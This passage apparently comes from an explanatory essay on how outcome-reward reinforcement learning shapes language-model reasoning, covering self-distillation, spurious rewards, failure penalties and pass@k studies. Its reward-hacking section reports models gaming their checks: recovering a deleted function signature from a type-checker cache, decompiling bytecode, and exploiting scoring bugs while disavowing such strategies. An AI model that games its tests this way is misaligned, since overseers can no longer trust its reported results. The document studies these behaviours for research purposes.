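Karpathy also warned Patel that a model asked to reflect on the same chapter ten times produces nearly the same reflection each time, and that training a model on too much of its own output makes the model worse. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) show how self-distillation can make a model's outputs less varied when the teacher's prompt contains one of the model's own successful solutions.

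Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the model uses the first four times as often as the second. An ideal outcome-reward policy that stays close to the original model keeps this 4:1 ratio, because both methods earn the same reward. In self-distillation, the example in the teacher's prompt shows the first method 80% of the time. If an example doubles the probability of its own method and halves that of the other, Nicolicioiu and colleagues' formula gives a new ratio of about 9:1. If the process repeats with fresh examples from the model's new mix, the ratio becomes about 28:1, and with further rounds the second method disappears even though it works as well as the first.

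In a test of this, Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph where several routes led to the goal, some shorter than others. Self-distillation often succeeded on the first attempt, but further attempts added little because they kept using the same routes. When links were removed so that fewer routes worked, self-distillation failed completely, while GRPO still solved some of the graphs.

Standard reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's answers. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found that GRPO reduced diversity on school-level word problems, while training a model on its own outputs did not. Self-distillation left diversity on these problems almost unchanged, but in only a single run. The diversity measure also counts wrong answers, so a higher score may only mean more varied mistakes.

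### Choosing what to tell the teacher

Much of this harm depends on what the teacher's prompt contains. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the evidence for mathematics. In one study it describes, by Kara and Ersoy, the best feedback was a critique that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the student's own style. Training with it produced scores 5.27 points higher than training with a reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution changes the teacher's predictions throughout the rollout, even where the student was right, whereas the critique changes them mainly at the errors.

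Showing the teacher the final answer can produce worse students than giving it no extra help. In another study Robert and Qader cite, which used a stronger model as the teacher, students scored 59.5 on a Chinese exam benchmark when the teacher's prompt contained the final answer, and 63.0 when it contained nothing extra. Hints that described the steps without carrying them out raised the score to 71.3. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information is safest when the student could have worked it out from what it has at test time.

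A critique that corrects only the wrong steps requires a model that can find them, and the model in Samanta and colleagues' restart experiments often could not.

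## Does outcome reward teach wrong reasoning?

Every alternative to outcome reward needs something extra, such as a critic, a judge or an explanation of the mistake. Adding it is easier to justify if outcome reward alone makes models reason badly.

Noise could have this effect if a useless habit spreads because it happened to occur in a few lucky rollouts. Bias could too, if the training rule pushes the wrong way on average, as GRPO's division by length does. A third possible cause is a checker that gives full marks to flawed work. A checker that grades only the final answer has this fault whenever the trainer also cares about the working. As with the flawed shortcut, assigning credit to each step more precisely can't fix a faulty checker.

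### Right answers from flawed solutions

An early comparison at DeepMind seemed to show that outcome training leads to worse reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. For outcome training, they put five worked examples in the prompt and had the model write 96 solutions to each problem. They then fine-tuned it on every solution with the right final answer, and repeated this for five rounds. For process training, they fine-tuned the model on solutions written by people. To test each model, they had it write 96 solutions per problem and scored its most common answer.

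The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time after outcome training and 22.3% after process training. But when people checked 200 solutions with right answers from each model, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-trained model's. By these figures, the outcome-trained model solved about 61% of the problems without a wrong step, and the process-trained model about 69%.

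The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the error rates are very uncertain. The outcome-trained model did worse whether both raters had to mark an error (7.9% against 4.8%) or one was enough (31.7% against 18.0%). Some of the mistakes may also have been in the English. In an example that the researchers chose because it was bad, the model writes that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", but its arithmetic is correct.

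The comparison also doesn't show that outcome training made the model's reasoning worse. The process-trained model learned from thousands of human solutions, and the paper gives no rate of flawed reasoning for the prompted model before outcome training. A cleaner test added outcome training to the process-trained model. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while flawed solutions rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Outcome training therefore had little effect on the reasoning of a model that had already learned from good examples.

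Flawed solutions remained because the filter kept any solution with the right answer. But the outcome labels contained more information about the reasoning than this filter used. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When a reward model was used to choose among each policy's solutions, the policy that had also been trained against a reward model had flawed working in 5.5% of its correct answers, compared with 12.4% for the policy trained directly on answers. The researchers caution that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to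 a right answer.

### Grading the working as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, by Xumeng Wen and colleagues, uses the same fact to argue that outcome reward improves reasoning. By the formula given earlier, GRPO makes sound reasoning more common as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

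To test this, Wen and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, the GRPO variant. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model scored clearly higher on this stricter measure, whether they allowed one attempt per problem or as many as 1,024.

There were too many long solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter language model graded the reasoning. It graded each solution several times, and the researchers scored the results in three ways, accepting a solution if any verdict was favourable, if most were, or only if all were. The trained model stayed ahead even under the strictest rule. The researchers also checked some of the hardest cases themselves. Repeated grading reduces random errors, but it wouldn't reveal a consistent bias, such as one towards the trained model's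 more explicit style.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training to see when the improvement began. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the start, and the stricter AIME 2024 score improved noticeably within 20 training steps. But after 180 steps, when the model got nearly all the easy training problems right, a substantial fraction of its solutions to those problems still contained flawed reasoning.

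Their formula suggests why. Suppose 70% of rollouts on a problem reason soundly. On a hard problem, sound reasoning might succeed 80% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%, which gives flawed rollouts an average advantage of −0.49. On an easy problem, the success rates might be 100% and 95%, which gives flawed rollouts an average advantage of only −0.035. About 89% of groups of eight rollouts on the easy problem would also contain only right answers and so give no update. Outcome reward therefore does little to correct flawed reasoning that usually reaches the right answer. This is again a limit of the checker, and more rollouts on the same easy problems would do little to overcome it.

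Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail. If the model learned something false in pretraining that happens to produce right answers, training would reinforce it. Their results on other benchmarks were also less clear. The gain was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, whose problems the base model could already solve within a few attempts, and there was no gain on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

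### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined flawed solutions that still earn outcome reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps, using PPO and rewarding correct answers. Four annotators then studied solutions that had the right answer but unsound reasoning, and the team sorted the flaws into six types.

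| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule holds for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
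| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A teacher might take off one mark for an unchecked condition, but a miracle step leaves out the reasoning altogether. In one problem, the model has to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tries two pairs that both fail, then writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks it only for n = 1, and declares it the only solution.

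Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had already learned the answers. They had it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems where the model's solution had miracle steps, and for 63% where it had other flaws. This fits the idea that the model remembers an answer from pretraining and gives it when its derivation fails. But this is only a correlation, and the answers to some of these problems may be easier to estimate.

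If the model does remember the answer, a miracle step might earn the reward nearly every time, while the model's own derivation often contains a slip. Exact credit for every token would therefore still favour recall. The fault is in the checker, as it is for most of the other types. The harmless errors are different because they don't change the chance of success, so their true advantage is zero and only noise can make them more or less common.

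The study doesn't establish that outcome reward increased miracle steps, because it mainly compares the model trained on outcome reward with one trained on a different reward, rather than with the same model before training. For the second reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each problem, and a smaller model learned to score solutions against them. The model trained this way made 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 under outcome reward, and left 113 conditions unchecked, compared with 232. It made more harmless errors, 118 compared with 67, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the model writing out more of its working. Rewarding the reasoning therefore changed it considerably. However, Gemini also identified the flaws in the models' solutions for the final evaluation. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts, but a judge that had no part in the training would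 be more convincing.

Larger models made the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. Some of the correct answers that leading models gave to these questions in 2025 also had unsound reasoning: 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, since the researchers picked questions likely to produce such mistakes.

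### Random rewards that raised scores

Experiments published in June 2025 cast doubt on whether rising scores show that a model has learned to reason at all. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with steadily worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
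|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from accurate rewards, but the effect depended on the model. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code and making up the output, since it had no way to run the code. The untrained model did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training with random rewards, the model wrote code in about 95% of its answers. If both success rates had stayed the same, this change alone would have added about 10 points. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this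 using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by more than 21 points.

On average, random rewards push every token up as often as down, yet they can make a habit more common. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clip, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many random updates, they argue, this bias favours whatever the model already does most. When they removed the clip, performance did not reliably improve, and separate runs got better or worse by chance. In a February 2026 revision, they made the clip their main explanation and warned that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

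Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. They also found that the official chat format lowers Qwen's score, so part of the apparent gain comes from adapting to the format.

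Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Accurate rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on a clean benchmark too. But the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to format its answers better.

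Neither explanation has settled the matter. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got nearly the opposite result: scores often rose without the clip and sometimes fell with it. They also found that the clip affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they estimate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clip's effect. This size comparison is a weaker objection than the contradictory training runs, because under random rewards the rest of the update averages out to zero, while a small bias adds up.

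Chen and colleagues think the model's strength matters most. They also saw gains in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, whereas the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way. To explain this, they calculate how much credit correct rollouts lose when rewards are random. But by their formula, the average loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given, regardless of the model's strength. The calculation can therefore explain why some models train more smoothly than others, but not why they improve. The Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation either, since they report that both its base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of prior exposure to MATH-500.

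Memorisation can't explain every gain from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues obtained large gains on synthetic arithmetic with some versions of OLMo-2. They also trained a version on strings of random tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction. This supports their view that the gains depend on what the prompt brings out in the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, clip settings and models.

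These experiments weaken some of the evidence for outcome reward, because a Qwen model's higher score on an old benchmark may show only that training brought out something the model already had. Wen and colleagues' result on AIME 2025 is more reliable than the one on AIME 2024, because when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems but for none of the AIME 2025 problems.

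In the same experiments, accurate rewards also made a model rely less on a method that worked badly for it. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, although it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Accurate rewards and rewards for its own most common answer made it write less code, but random rewards, rewards for wrong answers and rewards for format did not. In Qwen2.5-7B, which was also worse with code, switching from code to ordinary language accounted for 94% of the average gain from the rewards that changed its approach. Wen and colleagues say outcome reward should work this way, with the more successful method displacing the less successful one.

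### Text that seems to serve no purpose

Karpathy complained that when a rollout succeeds, training also reinforces the wrong turns in it. Readers of reasoning traces find repetition, abandoned ideas and text that is hard to follow, and the best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of Chinese and English. Giving every token the same credit could produce such text through noise, but it has several other possible causes.

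Some of the text that looks wasted may be useful. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better when it wrote Python code, even though the code never ran. Longer reasoning can also help. Wen and colleagues point out that their formula for sound and unsound reasoning applies equally well to long and short reasoning. If longer attempts succeed more often on average, GRPO makes the model write more, and the habit may carry over to easy problems that don't need it. GRPO also divides by length, which biases wrong answers toward being longer.

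The checker also contributes to mixed-language reasoning because it doesn't reward clarity. If a passage in two languages leads to the right answer as often as a passage in one, its true advantage is zero. Exact credit for every token would then stop noise from making such passages more common, but it wouldn't remove the ones the model already writes.

Wen and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read because sound reasoning and right answers were not linked closely enough in its base model. This explanation is doubtful, since a valid argument can still switch languages halfway through.

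Several training runs from the same starting model, at different batch sizes, could distinguish noise from bias. If noise is the cause, the runs should drift towards different odd habits, and larger batches should reduce the drift. If bias is the cause, every run should drift in the same direction, whatever the batch size. Another test would be to train one model with uniform credit and another with accurate credit for each step, keeping everything else the same, and compare how much of their text can be deleted without changing the answer. Without such evidence, uniform credit is only a plausible cause of useless text.

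### When cheating earns the reward

Reward hacking is entirely the fault of the task or the checker. Cursor describes two cases from the training of Composer 2.5. Its developers created practice tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working program. Composer had to write the feature again, and tests for the feature provided the reward. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's inputs and output. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. The developers discovered both cases with monitoring software.

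Credit assignment worked properly here, because searching the cache made the tests more likely to pass, so more precise credit would only teach the model to do it sooner. Suppose an attempt passes 30% of the time without the cache and 90% of the time with it, but only one rollout in a hundred uses it. The baseline is then 0.306, and using the cache has a true advantage of about +0.59. By the rough threshold used earlier, one or two appearances would be enough to distinguish this advantage from luck, compared with about 100 for the good idea that raised the success rate from 20% to 30%.

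A checker that makes random mistakes is much less dangerous than one whose mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce. If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, regardless of the working, the average advantage of every method shrinks to 80% of its true size but keeps its sign. Training is slower, but it still favours the methods that find right answers.

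Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The AI safety startup Gray Swan compares them in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results for 25 scenarios.

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
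| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. The figures don't show how much of the cheating comes from outcome reward, because they measure the behavior of finished models whose training differed in many ways. But if all these models were trained partly on outcome rewards, as reasoning models generally are, the low rates suggest that such training doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often.

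*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates them. The 13 models tested cheated at rates from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose only training after pretraining was on rewards for correct answers and format, had the highest rate. One model is not enough to establish the cause, but we would expect this result if the checker used in training were faulty.

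A model that cheats may still understand the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to score well, even though they could recognise that users wouldn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked.

NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to design training tasks so that unintended solutions don't earn a high reward. This gets harder as models improve. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy can exploit a flaw only if it is capable of the behaviour that triggers it, and Cursor found that Composer's workarounds became more sophisticated as the model improved. A task that was safe for training one model may therefore reward cheating by a more capable one.

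## Does outcome reward discard good ideas?

Training on outcome reward can discard good methods, just as it can preserve bad ones through reward hacking. A good idea gets no reward if every attempt at the problem fails. If it appears in a failed attempt, the optimiser makes it less likely, along with everything else in that attempt. Even an idea that works can disappear if the model more often reaches the same answer another way.

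### When every attempt fails

At a pass rate of 5%, a group of eight rollouts has a 66% chance of containing no success and so providing no training signal. Larger groups reduce that chance, but only slowly on very hard problems.

| Pass rate | All 8 fail | All 32 fail | All 128 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 88% |

A group of 32 uses four times as many rollouts as a group of eight, and most of its benefit comes from the extra rollouts, not from grouping them together. The limiting factor is the number of successes, which average one in 20 rollouts, and four separate groups of eight contain as many on average as one group of 32. Before any division by the standard deviation, GRPO's average update for a group of size $G$ is $(G-1)/G$ times the plain policy gradient, so the larger group's average update per rollout is only about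 11% stronger.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder problems more rollouts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) stops sampling a problem once the model gets it right, and if no attempt succeeds, it puts a past correct answer into the group. Reusing an answer takes little compute, but it can't help with a problem the model has never solved.

*DAPO* (2025) discards every group whose rollouts all fail or all succeed, and draws new problems until the batch is full. With Qwen2.5-32B, this raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five changes the paper added to GRPO one after another.

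However, resampling doesn't give hard problems more weight. A problem with a 5% pass rate still gives a usable group only about a third of the time, and dropping the unusable groups doesn't change the problem's average share of the update. Resampling does reduce noise, because each batch contains more usable groups. *Reinforce-Ada* objects that resampling favours problems of medium difficulty, but ordinary GRPO does too. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that on hard problems, resampling amplifies the penalties on wrong answers more than the rewards for right ones. But the average penalty rises only because it no longer includes wrong answers from the discarded groups, which had zero advantage.

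Discarding rollouts means generating more of them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that DAPO needed about three to six times as many samples per batch as other methods. For a model that judges image quality, *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports 1.87 times as many rollouts but only about 40% more training time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that researchers usually count only the steps that update the model, which makes resampling look more efficient than it is. It also calculates that, for a problem with pass rate $p$, getting at least one success and one failure takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ rollouts on average, which is three at a pass rate of 50%, about 20 at 5% and about 100 at 1%.

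Starting with easier problems gives the model more successes to learn from. Patel notes that self-play does this automatically, because a player matched against a near-equal wins about half the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that, with the same number of rollouts, training on problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results in all three of its model settings. But the trainer has to measure each problem's difficulty by sampling, and measure it again as the policy improves. Someone also has to supply the easier problems, which may not exist for an open research question.

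A trainer can also give hints. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, then continues with reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts succeeds. The gain doesn't come from outcome reward alone, because the teacher adds outside information. Hints don't always help. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Shan Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. None of them clearly improved on plain reinforcement learning when the model was tested on new problems.

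A model can still learn to solve a problem after failing every sampled attempt. *PRISM* (2026) tracked programming problems that an 8-billion-parameter Granite model had failed 16 times out of 16, and their pass rate rose steadily during reinforcement learning. The model could probably already solve some of them occasionally, since a problem with a 5% pass rate produces 16 failures in a row 44% of the time. But learning from one problem can also help the model solve another.

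### Penalties on correct steps

In a mixed group, the failed rollouts do produce an update, which makes their correct steps less likely, along with their mistakes. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how this affects correct answers. They used questions that a small model got right in only some of eight rollouts. They made a single GRPO update on one question, checked how the probability of its correct answers had changed, and restored the original weights before the next question. Many correct answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. When the failed rollouts were not penalized, the increase was often several times as large.

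This happens because lowering the probability of a step in a wrong answer also lowers the probability of similar steps in right ones, so the damage is greatest when the wrong answer is nearly right. In one example, the model has to count the odd primes below 30. There are nine, but one solution stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight. The most damaging penalties fell on words such as "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives the same effect for agents that use tools, and adds that it is stronger when the model gave the wrong action a low probability.

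However, this measurement covers only the correct answers in one group, after one update. Probability can move from those answers to other correct ones, and over many groups the plain policy gradient still raises the pass rate. In full training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing all penalties lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%, while removing only the most damaging ones raised it to 41.9%. Most of that gain comes from solving one more AIME problem, but the selective method also beat GRPO on average with three other Qwen models.

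In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its failed attempts. They used 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem.

| Rollouts used in training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
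| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Failures, plus successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The gains in pass@1 on MATH are weak evidence of better reasoning, because random rewards also greatly raised this model's score on MATH problems. The differences in pass@256 are more informative. Training on successes alone lowered the model's pass@256 on MATH by nearly six points, while training on failures alone did not lower it. The AIME figures are less reliable, since each problem is worth 3.3 points.

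Penalizing failures preserves variety because it leaves open the other steps the model finds plausible. Suppose the model gives a wrong step a probability of 50% and two good steps 30% and 20%. If it takes the wrong step and fails, the penalty lowers that step's score and raises the scores of the two good steps in the ratio 3 to 2. If it takes the first good step and succeeds, the reward raises that step's score and lowers the scores of both alternatives, including the other good step, so repeated successes narrow the choice. Penalties are also small on tokens the model is nearly certain of, which protects routine language, and they stop once the model stops failing.

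The two results are compatible because Deng and colleagues follow particular correct answers, while Zhu and colleagues test whether the model can still reach any correct answer. When a penalty makes a wrong answer less likely, the lost probability moves to alternatives the model already favours. In a strong model many of those are correct, even if one particular correct answer becomes less likely. Both studies also suggest that penalties are useful overall, since removing them lowered accuracy in one and variety in the other.

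However, a penalty doesn't identify the right alternative, so this method relies on the model's existing knowledge. Zhu and colleagues mainly tested Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. Performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone, but not when successes were also given a small weight.

### Solving more often, but solving less

Yue and colleagues started the main dispute over whether outcome reward narrows what a model can do. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by measuring how many problems each could solve given many attempts.

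A model's one-attempt accuracy can rise even as it loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 30%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested two models on programming and one on mathematics with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems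 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

The loss in pass@256 grew with training. After 150 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on 821 held-out competition problems had risen from 10.2% to 25.1%, while its pass@256 had slipped only from 69.1% to 68.3%. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The choice of algorithm made little difference early on, and all six methods tested ended within about two points of the base model's pass@256. One of them was PPO, which uses a critic to divide credit among the steps, so dividing credit this way did not much change the range of problems the model could solve. On MATH-500, however, most of the trained models stayed slightly ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts.

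Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' advantage, since a model with a thousand attempts may hit an AIME answer by chance. Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to the hardest AIME problems by hand. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. But when Wen and colleagues required sound reasoning as well as the right answer, their trained model stayed ahead even at 1,024 attempts. Guessing therefore probably contributes to the base models' advantage on AIME, but it can't explain the same advantage in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

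### How common successes crowd out rare ones

Outcome reward could make some correct methods disappear even though it rewards every correct answer. Suppose the model uses one correct method in 16% of rollouts and another in 4%, and fails in the other 80%. Both methods have an advantage of +0.8, but the optimiser reinforces the first method four times as often. In a simple model with one adjustable score for each option, the first method's score initially rises four times as fast.

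When this model's success rate reaches 91%, it uses the first method in about 87% of rollouts and the second in about 4%. The ratio has risen from 4:1 to about 20:1, although both methods earn the same reward. This calculation uses the exact average gradient, so neither noise nor misplaced credit causes the shift. In practice, chance makes the shift worse, because a group of eight rollouts has a 72% chance of not containing the second method, and every success of the first method then makes the second less likely.

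Relying on the first method does no harm on this problem, but losing the second matters when another problem can be solved only that way. Patel suspects this is why models can win programming competitions yet leave foreseeable bugs in ordinary code. In this explanation, training reinforces a simple rule that matches problems to familiar solutions because the rule often succeeds, while the more general habit of stepping back to think appears too rarely for training to reinforce it. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with how outcome reward works.

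*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) shows how complete the loss can be. The researchers gave a model 320 attempts at each of 150 problems at different points in training. At step 50, it solved 91 of them. By step 275, it could no longer solve 33 of those 91 and had gained no new ones. It still solved none of the 33 with as many as 2,048 attempts at each. It needed no more than 64 attempts to solve each of 33 comparable problems that it had not lost.

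The damage varies by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts the distinct types of correct solution that a trained model can produce. Raising the number of attempts from eight to 64 revealed almost no new types on one task, but between 0.4 and 1 more per problem on a planning task.

One simple remedy is to give successes less weight, as Zhu and colleagues did. Another is DAPO's looser version of GRPO's clip, which lets a rare token's probability rise by 28% in one update instead of 20% and kept the model's outputs more varied. Yue and colleagues tried raising the sampling temperature of their trained models, so that unlikely tokens were chosen more often, but this helped only slightly.

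### Can training produce new solutions?

Yue and colleagues also concluded that the base model could already produce every solution the trained models found. One reply is that the training runs were too short. The 2025 ProRL paper reported that prolonged training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed under extensive sampling.

Yang's results are less favourable to that reply. He compared 20 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, which could already reason at length. He divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the earlier model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, minus the reverse cases, was never more than 2.1 percentage points on any of his four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For ProRL v2,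 a later version of the method, the whole gain on physics at its 8,000-token limit came from finishing in time.

ProRL v2's figure depends on the definition of "unsolved". It would be 6.7 points if problems on which the earlier model never succeeded but sometimes ran out of tokens also counted. But of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just five still appeared to be discoveries after Yang resampled or read the solutions. In the largest batch, which had 121 problems, the earlier model solved 87 when it got 56 more attempts.

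The same data show little loss in the range of problems the model can solve. With a 16,000-token limit, only the trained model solved a physics problem in 392 cases, and only the earlier model did in 457. But the data cover eight attempts per problem, too few to reveal the losses that Yue and colleagues found at 128 or more attempts.

The best evidence that outcome reward can create a new method comes from an artificial task. Azwar Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Andrew Saxe (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026) trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for shortening them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for well-formed steps and the right final letter. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too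 many tokens.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", a step that was not in its pretraining data. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that these shortcuts were valid.

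Learning from failures was important here too. Training only on successful rollouts improved results faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. If an invalid step appears in two of three successes and in all five failures, training only on successes teaches the model to copy it, whereas GRPO makes it less likely because it is more common among the failures.

The new shortcuts also required pretraining data with several shortening steps in a row. The same number of shortening steps scattered through the data was not enough.

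The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied a type of shortcut that its training had never required, and did so correctly in seven of nine cases.

These results conflict less with Yang's than they first appear to. The token limit made the problems hard, so with a higher limit the original model might have solved them one step at a time. By Yang's measure, much of the gain could count as finishing within the limit. But the model had learned a valid procedure it didn't have before. Training with outcome reward can produce new methods from familiar steps, even if it rarely does so in the released models Yang tested.

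### What solved open problems can show

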